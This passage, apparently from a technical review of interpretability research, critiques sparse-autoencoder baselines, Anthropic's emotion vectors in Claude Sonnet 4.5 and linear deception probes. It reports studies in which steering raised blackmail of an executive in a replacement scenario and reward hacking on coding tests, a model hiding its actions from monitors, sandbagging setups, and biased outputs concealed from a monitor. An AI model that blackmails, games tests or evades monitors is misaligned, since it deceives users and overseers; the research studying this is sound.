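Rx = (RD)z

The directions have changed from D to RD, but the sparse list z is the same, so an SAE has the same kind of structure to find. Real networks also contain non-linear steps. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks with such steps preserve sparse structure and may add to it. They left open which effect matters more in transformers. Language probably contributes too, since most words are rare and a feature for one word is therefore sparse from the start. On chess games, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

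The label "record" is true of the random network, but it doesn't show that the network had learned a concept. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and this did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In random networks, most features responded mainly to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks the spread grew in later layers. Some features in the trained networks had both a wide spread and a high label score, such as one at layer 20 that responds to parts of surnames and scores 0.900.

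### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues put the randomness in the SAE instead of the network. They began with artificial data, where they knew the right features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct level of sparsity. In the more realistic version, the most common features could appear about 20,000 times as often as the rarest.

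All four designs explained about 71% of the variance on this version. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common, while TopK recovered 43%. Rare features contribute so little to the average error that an SAE can miss thousands of them and still reconstruct the data well. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. In a simpler version with equally common features, BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 (with a cosine similarity above 0.8), while TopK recovered 99.9%.

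Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations, so the team compared fully trained SAEs with three kinds that were partly random. A frozen decoder keeps its random feature directions throughout training. In a soft-frozen decoder, training can adjust each direction but must keep its cosine similarity with the random starting direction at 0.8 or more. A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which inputs activate a feature, and training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.

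In the paper's main comparison, the partly random SAEs score 0.87 for interpretability, measured by the label score, and the fully trained ones score 0.90. On sparse probing, the partly random SAEs score 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72. This test picks the single feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession or a language, and measures how accurately a probe on that feature classifies new examples. On causal editing, the partly random SAEs score 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. This test changes features to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still giving French as the language Parisians speak.

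No single baseline achieved all of these results. The table shows the scores for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

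The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The paper's word "match" is therefore too strong as a general description of the baselines' performance. Full training usually helps, but often by so little that the absolute score barely reflects it.

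The baselines are also not fully random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen feature has practically no chance of lining up fully with a given concept, but it can learn to align substantially with one. When they raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, the score for causal editing fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the score for sparse probing from 0.659 to 0.637. These modest losses make partial learning a less convincing explanation for the whole result.

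The choice of baseline matters most for the labels. A label score depends on which texts activate a feature, and the encoder determines that. In both frozen-decoder versions the encoder trains freely, so their high label scores may reflect patterns that it learned. The frozen encoder is the stricter comparison. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so label scores can fall when the activation patterns are random. Still, a random pattern applied to the activations of a trained network often gives a feature that a language model can describe, as it did for that 30%.

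Sparse probing has a related weakness, because choosing the best of 73,728 features is the same kind of search as choosing the best of 1,000 random directions, although the probe is tested on new examples. Guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained SAE scores 0.221 above that and the frozen encoder 0.138, so random activation patterns alone account for more than 60% of the apparent success.

### More realistic artificial data

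A defender of SAEs could answer that the artificial data were too simple because their features occur independently. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with some of the structure researchers expect in language. It has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. Many of them form trees, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent "dog" is. Features can also be correlated. The SAEs have 4,096 features, fewer than the data, because researchers believe that real networks also contain more features than any SAE can represent.

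Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature it most resembled. Matryoshka SAEs did best of the SAE designs, with an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for probes trained with the correct labels. This score is consistent with the 7–9% recovery that Korznikov and colleagues reported, because F1 measures how well the SAE's features follow their nearest matches, while recovery measures how many of the true features have a match. An SAE with 4,096 features could not match all 16,384 true features, however high its F1 score.

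The two studies' rankings of SAE designs are harder to reconcile. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and measured the average similarity between each true feature and the closest SAE feature. With 20 features active at a time, TopK scored 0.644 and Matryoshka came last with 0.309. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include plain TopK, and they used different training settings and measures. Their Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK and JumpReLU, both of which had beaten Matryoshka in the other study. Even when the true features are known, a verdict on SAEs depends heavily on the design, the settings and the definition of success. TopK's advantage on artificial data also did not carry over to Gemma, where its partly random versions remained competitive with the fully trained one.

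Both teams found that good reconstruction can accompany poor features. A design called Matching Pursuit, which selects features one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next, reconstructed the SynthSAEBench data best but recovered its features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the data better but recovered the features even less well.

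The answer key in these experiments is independent of the SAE but still depends on the theory behind SAEs. The researchers made every true feature a linear direction because SAEs are designed to find linear directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts in real networks may not be single directions, and that nobody knows the right number of features or how strongly they should overlap. They present the benchmark as a minimum requirement. Failures on it are more informative than successes, because an SAE that fails when its central assumption is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real network, while one that succeeds might still fail there.

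Researchers can't run this test on automated labels, because an artificial direction has no texts for a language model to describe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked three other common SAE scores against known features and got mixed results. Sparse probing scores generally rose with the SAE's true quality, but a score based on removing a spurious correlation put a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. For labels, Chanin could measure only consistency. Rerunning the procedure on an unchanged SAE with different random seeds gave scores around 0.839, and two single runs had to differ by about 0.016 before the difference was reliable. By that rough guide, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real, but a repeatable gap doesn't show that the higher-scoring SAE has truer features.

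### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis, which found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this experiment and treats the results from random networks as the same kind of warning. It proposes that researchers regard an explanation as an estimate from a limited sample of a network's activity and test it against a null hypothesis, as they would any other estimate.

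The simplest null hypothesis is that a random network would do just as well. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and records its score, then repeats the whole analysis on B networks with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

The paper uses B = 20. If no random network reaches the trained network's score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one does, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant.

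The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, an earlier language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did far better than guessing at every layer, but the difference from random networks was not significant at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. In Pythia, probes for the location of places beat probes on networks with random weights and trained embeddings by the final layers. The test can therefore reject some findings and keep others. A rejection means that the probe's accuracy is no evidence that training put the information in the activations. The information may still be there, since words such as "awful" pass through a random network too.

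*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this comparison "a very low bar", because a result can beat every random network and still have several incompatible explanations. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different values of its parameters always predict different data. Many interpretability questions lack this property. "Legal duties" and "the word 'shall'" predict nearly the same activations on the tenancy agreement, and a comparison with twenty random networks would not help anyone choose between them. Like Rubinov, the paper recommends comparing explanations with serious rivals. It also recommends reporting the remaining uncertainty as a range of explanations that fit.

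A label could also score 0.96 and still describe a feature that would not appear if the SAE were trained again. Paulo and Belrose, whose result Chanin cites, trained the same SAE with different random seeds and found that only about 30% of the features were shared between runs.

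## Emotion vectors in Claude

An SAE produces directions, which someone then names. A researcher can instead start with a list of words and build a direction for each one. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was made by their employer, Anthropic. Steering with the direction they named "desperate" made the model more likely to blackmail someone and to cheat on programming tasks. They conclude that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations influence what it does, but not that it feels anything.

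### From 171 words to 171 vectors

The researchers drew up a list of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each emotion and each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, they asked Sonnet 4.5 for 12 short stories about a character feeling that emotion, or 205,200 stories in all. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the model had to convey the emotion through things like behaviour, dialogue and circumstances.

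The team then fed the stories back through the model and averaged the activations at each layer, starting at the 50th token of each story. If mₑ is the average over all stories for emotion e, the vector for that emotion is

vₑ = mₑ − (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₇₁) / 171

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. To reduce other influences unrelated to emotion, the team also ran neutral dialogues through the model, found the main directions in which the model's activations varied, and removed those directions from every vector.

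The researchers therefore chose the vocabulary. The labels came from their prompts, since a story counted as "desperate" if they had asked for a desperate character. As a check, they read ten stories for each of 30 emotions, about 0.15% of the total. Having the model under study write the stories makes sense because they show what it associates with a word. But whatever else the model habitually puts into stories about desperate people also ends up in the vector.

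The researchers also chose the long series of tests they used to justify their labels. Some of these tests could have exposed a badly chosen word much more easily than others.

### Tests on new text

The team ran the vectors over a large collection of documents and conversations not used to build them. They judged that the passages with the highest projections fitted the emotion words, and they published examples instead of a score. They also wrote 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as news of a daughter's first steps for "happy", and the matching vectors responded strongly. In another test, they changed only the dose of Tylenol in a user's message. As it rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. A response to danger can explain this change, whereas a response to emotional language alone cannot, because only the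 number differed.

A vector or probe can fail a test on new documents, as one of the team's probes did. They had trained it to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker wasn't showing it. On held-out examples from the same five kinds of scenario, it chose the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. Those results didn't reveal a problem, but the ordinary documents that activated the probe most contained little discernible emotion, and the team concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training data.

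The team then compared the vectors with each other. The direction along which they differ most accounts for 26% of their variance and runs from fear to joy. The second accounts for 15%. In an earlier study, people had rated emotion words for valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), and 45 of those words were on the team's list. For these words, position along the first direction correlated with valence at 0.81, and position along the second correlated with arousal at 0.66.

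These ratings came from outside the team, but they are an easy test to pass. Sofroniew and colleagues call the result a sanity check and expect that a simple model of word meanings might show a similar structure. Stories written on request from 171 English words would almost certainly reflect how those words relate to each other.

### Preferences, blackmail and cheating

To measure the model's preferences, the team had it choose one activity from every possible pair in a set of 64, with each pair shown in both orders. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher when the "blissful" vector activated more strongly as the model read about them, with a correlation of 0.71. For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74.

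The team then steered the model with 35 of the vectors while it read half of the activities, with the other half unsteered as a control. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, a vector's steering effect correlated at 0.85 with its original correlation with preference.

The experiment used a high steering strength of 0.5, meaning the added vector was half as long as a typical activation. At 0.3, "blissful" led the model to call defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, its description of the same activity was about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. Part of the 212-point rise may therefore come from the model losing track of the activity. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that strong steering can confuse the model in this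 way.

The behavioural experiments used much weaker steering. In one, the model plays an email assistant that learns from company emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The team used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version was too aware of being tested ever to blackmail anyone in this scenario. In another experiment, the model has to write code that passes a set of tests, but no honest solution can pass them all. The model can say so or it can cheat, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases. Researchers call this reward hacking. The table gives results at a strength of 0.05 for one blackmail scenario and one coding task:

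| Outcome | Vector | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail | calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Reward hacking | desperate | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Reward hacking | calm | 100% | 30% | 0% |

Across all seven coding tasks, reward hacking rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it.

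These results are more specific than the preference results. Claude's pleasantness ratings of the emotion words had a correlation of 0.76 with how closely each vector tracked preference, so a single pleasant–unpleasant direction might explain much of the preference results. It can't explain the blackmail results, because steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. Other effects were harder to foresee. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, apparently by removing the model's hesitation. Moderate steering towards "angry" also increased it, but with stronger steering the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage.

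### Comparisons with other directions

The table shows that steering in opposite directions had opposite effects. If steering just disrupted the model, the effects would probably be similar in both directions, so disruption is an unlikely explanation. The team also checked that the vectors did not just encode the plots of the stories. When they steered the model while asking "What just happened?", it did not invent events from the stories.

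The closest thing to a control using another kind of direction was a set of 15 vectors built from dialogues in which a speaker hides an emotion. The team had hoped these would capture the speaker's internal state. But they activated most strongly on passages where people denied or deflected an emotion, as in "I am not angry", so the researchers labeled them "emotion deflection" vectors instead. Steering with these vectors had a small or insignificant effect on blackmail, so being built from emotional text is not enough for a vector to change the blackmail rate.

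Sofroniew and colleagues report no steering with random directions or with non-emotional concepts, such as urgency, in their blackmail and reward-hacking experiments. Later studies of other models have used random controls. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compared emotion vectors with random vectors of the same length and with vectors perpendicular to them. The emotion vectors selectively raised the probability of one emotion, and neither kind of control did. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) also used random vectors of equal length as controls for a vector that runs from unpleasant to pleasant.

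Independent judges can also help. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three blind raters all agreed that steering between joy and anger shifted the tone of a model's text as intended, although steering towards anger also made the text incoherent. But emotional tone is much closer to the meaning of an emotion word than blackmail is.

Random directions are also a weak comparison, as they were for the legal-text direction. Comparing the "desperate" vector with a vector for urgency or for having no options left, built by the same method, would be a stricter test of its label.

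### Emotions or situations

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the recipe can find only what correlates with human emotion categories. Peiris describes its result as "a projection of a richer space onto 171 human-chosen axes". Anything at right angles to all 171 vectors would be invisible to a monitor that reads only their activity. If r is a component of this kind, then v·r = 0 for every emotion vector v, and

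v·(h + r) = v·h + v·r = v·h

All 171 readings stay the same however large r is, and such components can lie in many dimensions. Subtracting the overall average makes the vectors add up to zero, so they span at most 170 dimensions. Anthropic has not published the size of Sonnet 4.5's activations, but in Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model on which someone else repeated the study, they have 5,376 entries. In Gemma, the emotion vectors therefore leave at least 5,206 dimensions unspanned.

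Peiris asserts this much as a fact about the method, and the algebra supports it. Peiris leaves open the empirical question of how much of the model's activity the vectors capture. Peiris also presents two hypotheses about what drives the behaviour. On the first, the model has functional emotions, so something that works like desperation pushes it towards extreme measures. On the second, the model represents situations, such as having few options and little time left, and the "desperate" vector responds because people describe such situations in emotional language. Peiris considers both hypotheses compatible with most of the published results, but clearly prefers the second.

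Some details that Sofroniew and colleagues published also fit the second hypothesis. They prompted the model to convey each emotion partly through "situational context". In one of the sample stories for "desperate", a man whose rent cheque has bounced takes his belongings to a pawn shop, "his last option". In one for "calm", a man learns that his promotion party has been cancelled and continues with his reports. The model wrote about the same 100 topics for every emotion but added different circumstances for different emotions. When the team sorted the vectors into ten clusters, "desperate" fell into the same cluster as "stuck" and "trapped", which describe situations at least as much as feelings.

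Peiris relies mainly on Anthropic's published safety assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Steering that model with vectors for negative emotions reduced destructive actions, and so did steering with a vector for the personality trait "perfectionist". Peiris suggests that both kinds of vector put the model into a careful, risk-aware context. On tasks that the model kept failing, activation of the "desperate" vector was high while the model had no way forward and dropped once it found one, even a cheat. This pattern fits either hypothesis, since people also feel less desperate when they find a way out.

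Two of Peiris's other arguments are weaker. Peiris treats it as an anomaly that "satisfied" became more active while the model presented an incorrect proof, but people who wrongly think they have finished a proof are satisfied too. Peiris also writes that steering towards desperation changed the model's tone but not its behaviour. This reverses the original finding, in which reward hacking rose sharply and the transcript that Sofroniew and colleagues discuss showed no clear sign of desperation.

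The most useful part of Peiris's paper is its proposal to run the emotion vectors on two episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it had done. Anthropic analysed these episodes with SAE features and with descriptions of activations written by a second language model, but reported no readings from the emotion vectors. If the vectors' activations stay flat while features for concealment and avoiding suspicion are active, a monitor for desperation would miss this kind of misbehaviour.

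Even that result would not show what the "desperate" vector represents in the blackmail and coding experiments. To separate the two hypotheses, researchers would need cases like the women doctors in the translation example, such as stories about calm people who have no options left and desperate people who still have many options.

The original study contains some evidence of meaning outside the 171 vectors. The team took the deflection vectors and removed the directions that account for 99% of the variance among the emotion vectors. The remaining vectors had about 80% of their original length, and the passages that activated them most were still about emotions that people weren't expressing.

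### The choice of a name

The strongest reply to Peiris is that the researchers' choice of 171 words has no bearing on whether an email counts as a threat to reveal an affair, or whether a program works only on its test cases. The names also had some predictive value. The team expected "desperate" to go with blackmail and "calm" to go against it, and steering confirmed both expectations in a setting very different from the short stories. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, similarly defends psychological language on the grounds that calling the model "desperate" refers to a measurable pattern of activity with demonstrable effects on behaviour.

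This reply successfully defends the claim that the direction matters. The name is harder to defend. The steering experiment estimates

P(blackmail | h is replaced by h + αv)

This expression uses the vector v but not its name, so blackmail would still have risen from 22% to 72% if the team had called the vector "out of options". The correlation of 0.85 in the preference experiment would also stay the same if someone shuffled the names among the 35 vectors, because it compares two measurements of each vector.

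The choice of name has practical consequences. Anthropic suggests monitoring for spikes in the "desperation" vector and teaching models not to associate failed software tests with desperation. If the vector instead represents having few options left, training a model to write calmly about failed tests might change its tone without removing the cause of the cheating.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi and colleagues, uses the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to match claims like these to their evidence. The first rung covers associations, such as "the vector is more active in transcripts with blackmail". The second covers the effects of interventions, such as "adding the vector makes blackmail more common". The third covers counterfactual claims about a single case, such as "without this activity, the model would not have sent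 this email". Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. The readings along individual blackmail transcripts are on the first rung and the steering results are on the second, so neither establishes that desperation caused the email in any particular transcript.

Evidence at the right level can still fit several explanations, just as it fit both "legal text" and "official prose". For the "desperate" vector, the possible explanations include desperation, urgency and a lack of options.

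Joshi and colleagues give the example of a vector that reliably makes a model more polite or more likely to refuse requests. They conclude that such a vector lets researchers control the model's behaviour, but does not show that the model uses the concept of politeness or refusal in its own computation. The vector might mix several concepts, or work through a route that the model does not normally use. For the stronger claim, they ask for evidence that the vector works in new settings, that its effects are specific, and ideally that it combines with the model's other computations as the concept should. There is good evidence that the emotion vectors work in new settings, since vectors made from short stories affected choices, emails and code. The evidence for specificity is weaker, because the blackmail experiments included no rival concept from outside the emotional vocabulary.

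Researchers have to define their variables before they can start a causal analysis, so a better experiment doesn't settle which concepts to test. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made this point about obesity in 2016. The question "Does obesity cause death?" is not yet clear, because losing weight through exercise, surgery or illness can have different effects. "Does desperation cause blackmail?" has the same problem. Researchers who use steering make the question precise by defining desperation as one particular vector, but they could have defined it differently.

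Sofroniew and colleagues tried some of these other definitions. They built a second set of vectors from dialogues between a person and an AI, using the emotion of whoever was speaking. On the 12 messages with implied emotions, the activity of one set explained 66% of the variance in the other on average, but the agreement was much lower for "calm" and "loving". The meaning of the "calm" vector, one of the two behind the main behavioural results, therefore depends noticeably on the texts used to build it. A third set, for the emotion of the other person in the dialogue, was nearly at right angles to the second, and steering with the third set's "angry" vector made the model apologise. So the word "angry" isn't enough to determine which direction a researcher should test.

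### Repeating the study on Llama and Gemma

Two outside projects applied the method to open models. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, and reported similar results for reading emotions. For 9 of 12 messages with an implied emotion, the intended vector had the highest activity of the 12 tested. The "hostile" vector's correlation with preference was −0.71, close to the original −0.74.

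Steering had the opposite effect from the one in Claude. The correlation was −0.962, compared with 0.85 in Claude, and only 3 of 35 vectors moved preferences in the expected direction. The changes were also tiny. Steering with "content" lowered scores by 4.6 points on average, whereas "blissful" had raised them by 212 in Claude.

Hong set two criteria for steering. The first required at least 25 of the 35 vectors to have the expected sign, and the result failed it. The second required only a correlation larger than 0.4 in absolute value, so −0.962 passed, and Hong describes it as confirming "robust causal structure". The correlation does suggest that the vectors affect preferences in an orderly way, but because the second criterion ignores sign, a result can pass it while contradicting the one Hong was trying to reproduce.

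Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training. Positive emotions raised the scores of helpful activities but lowered those of unsafe ones even more, so the average fell. This may describe what happened, but it doesn't fully explain it. An earlier run on the same model, with the same safety training but only 30 emotions, had a correlation of 0.868, and all ten vectors that Hong checked had the expected sign.

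The second project, *Gemotions*, studied Gemma 4 31B but used a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, to write the stories. This removes one of the original dependencies, since the model under study no longer supplied its own examples. Valence was again the main direction, explaining 32–39% of the variance in each of the 11 layers tested. The second direction ran from spiteful and stubborn to serene and nostalgic, which doesn't clearly match arousal.

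The project's test on outside documents is hard to interpret. Averaged over 5,000 samples, the most active vectors were "reflective", "lonely" and "desperate", in that order, in both a general collection of text and conversations with chatbots. The researchers treat this agreement as validation. But collections this different should probably differ in emotional content, so the identical order may reflect a constant offset in the model's activations.

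For blackmail, the differences were in the expected direction but small. Gemma blackmailed in 86% of 100 unsteered trials, 89% with "desperate" added, 91% with "calm" subtracted and 82% with "calm" added. The difference between 86% and 89% could easily be due to chance. Even the largest gap, between 82% and 91%, has a p-value of about 0.06 in a standard two-proportion test. *Gemotions* presents these differences as proof of causal influence, but 100 trials per condition are too few for that. The unsteered rate of 86% also left little room for an increase. Like the original study, the project reports no steering with random directions.

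Both projects involved different researchers and a different model but kept a vocabulary of 171 emotions. Hong's list differs slightly from Anthropic's, which doesn't include "soothed", "repulsed" or "revolted". But these are also emotion words, so the change doesn't test whether emotions are the right kind of concept. To test that, someone could apply the same method to a list of situations, such as "cornered", "unobserved" and "nearly out of time", and compare how strongly those vectors and the emotion vectors change the rate of blackmail.

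## Deception probes trained on researchers' own labels

Deception is harder to label than a threat to reveal an affair, which anyone can recognize by reading the email that contains it. Deception depends on what a model believes and what it is trying to achieve, and nobody observes either directly. A model that gives the wrong date for a treaty may be mistaken, playing a liar at the user's request, or trying to mislead the user, and the sentence can be the same in all three cases. Researchers who train a probe to detect deception still have to mark each example as deceptive or honest, and they rely on their own idea of deception to do it.

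### Probes for true and false sentences

The first probes of this kind avoided the problem by predicting whether a sentence was true. Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and tested each probe on a topic it had not been trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for a model from Meta and got 81–83% accuracy on scientific facts. When they negated the sentences, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A probe that ignored the negation would have scored about 18%, so the negation changed some predictions, but too few. Even after they added the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, accuracy reached only 53–60%.

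Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in simple sentences, which they could show because negating a sentence reverses its truth value whatever the researchers think. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler later trained on both plain and negated sentences. They reported in *Truth is Universal* 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies, although a false sentence is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false.

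### Training on instructions to be dishonest

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tried to capture the intention to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the recipe. The researchers take a factual statement and present it as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They discard the last five tokens, so the probe sees "The blue whale is the" before the sentence becomes true or false. From the activations h at each remaining token, the probe estimates

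P(dishonest instruction | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

As in the legal-text probe, w and b are the learned weights and offset. The researchers score a new reply by averaging the probe's output over the reply's tokens.

The training label records which instruction was in the prompt. The model did not write the statement, and nobody checked whether it was deceiving anyone. The method therefore relies on activations after "pretend you are a deceptive person" sharing something with activations during real deception.

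The test scenarios were more varied. In one, the model played a character with an opportunity to lie. In two others, it played a trader who had used inside information and had to report on the trade or confirm that no such information was involved. In a fourth, called sandbagging, its instructions were to do badly on certain tasks on purpose. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the replies. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, reused these datasets and published the label counts:

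| Scenario | Honest | Ambiguous | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 59 | 140 | 172 |
| Insider trading, report | 194 | 218 | 61 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 38 | 29 | 84 |
| Sandbagging | 375 | 379 | 246 |

Yoo and Skapars left out the 766 ambiguous replies, 38% of the 1,995. This is reasonable for training, but their scores therefore cover only the replies that were easy for GPT-4o to classify.

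Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored an AUROC above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging. AUROC, which Heap and colleagues used for feature labels, is a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the probe as an alarm also requires a threshold, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues aimed for one that would flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. They reported that the probe caught 96% of the deceptive replies in the role-playing scenario. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of the average for each reply. With this corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. The AUROC figures are unaffected because they don't depend on a threshold.

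A 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary chat is also weak evidence of the rate on other kinds of text. Parrack and colleagues, whose work Natarajan and colleagues summarise, found that these probes often flag fiction and harmless role-play.

That kind of false alarm points to a partial circularity in the evaluation. The model is instructed to play a deceptive person in the training prompts and to underperform in the sandbagging test. A probe that detects "playing a dishonest character" could do well on both, and the score would not reveal the mistake, because the researchers used the same idea of deception to create the training data and label the tests. The insider-trading tests are better evidence because the trader has a reason to lie but is not ordered to. More recent work still uses one definition for both training and testing. For *AgentDecept* (2026), researchers had a language model write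 deceptive and honest dialogues based on their definitions of concealment and equivocation, then trained their probes on those dialogues.

### Stick insects, actors and a model called Qwen

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks the examples it needs to test such probes. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai also co-wrote the probe paper. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, and argue that much simpler behaviour can look the same.

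A stick insect's shape misleads predators. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without thinking about its owner's beliefs. To find out, one could watch what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model trained to summarise loan applications. It was rewarded for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have been concealing its reasons or just have acquired a habit. They guess it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they think only further experiments could settle it.

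Role-play is a second source of confusion. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, contains a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent and the president asks whether there has been a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach in a reply full of stage directions, such as "My voice is steady and firm". MASK would label this dishonest, although a novelist who writes the same scene isn't lying to anyone. Smith and colleagues asked Google models how plausible the MASK prompts were, and most rated them less plausible than prompts from real users. The question itself may have led the models to give lower ratings, but Gemini wrote the stage directions before it was asked about plausibility.

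In another example, a user told Gemma 3 27B that a correct answer to a virology question would help build a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A wrong answer to a question the model can answer would normally count as deception. But Gemma told the user the answer was wrong, so it may have been combining a refusal with the instruction to reply with one letter. Smith and colleagues also consider that it may have been trying to deceive the user and failed to leave out the explanation.

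Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the team told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it said it was Qwen. This contradicts what it says elsewhere, so a researcher might label it a lie. But Gemini usually kept to the claim even after the user told it to stop role-playing, whereas the same request almost always ended role-play as the characters from MASK. The claim also didn't persist when the instruction was "Pretend you are Qwen." Smith and colleagues think the original prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case the reply was honest.

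The same problem of inference underlies all these cases. An observer who knows what an animal wants and sees what it does can often work out what it believes. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, and in a plain conversation the only actions to observe are the words it produces.

The paper considers five ways round the problem:

1. Researchers could look for statements the model knows to be false, and ignore intent. They would still have to establish what the model believes.
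2. They could take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This works when the model writes that it intends to deceive. But deception that never appears in the reasoning would count as honest, so the test couldn't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of written plans to deceive.
3. They could train a chosen belief into a model. They would then have to check that training had succeeded, which raises the original question again.
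4. They could study agents in realistic tasks, whose actions can contradict their words. Such cases have more possible explanations and may involve no strategy at all.
5. They could hope that probes trained on simple deception also detect the strategic kind. This may turn out to be true, but nobody can test it without labelled examples of strategic deception.

Smith and colleagues consider most of these worth pursuing. Their argument shows that a high score on existing tests is weak evidence that a probe would detect strategic deception. It doesn't show that existing probes fail.

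### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) took the first route in *Liars' Bench*, a benchmark of lies and honest replies from four open models. It covers seven settings, which differ in why the model lies and what it lies about.

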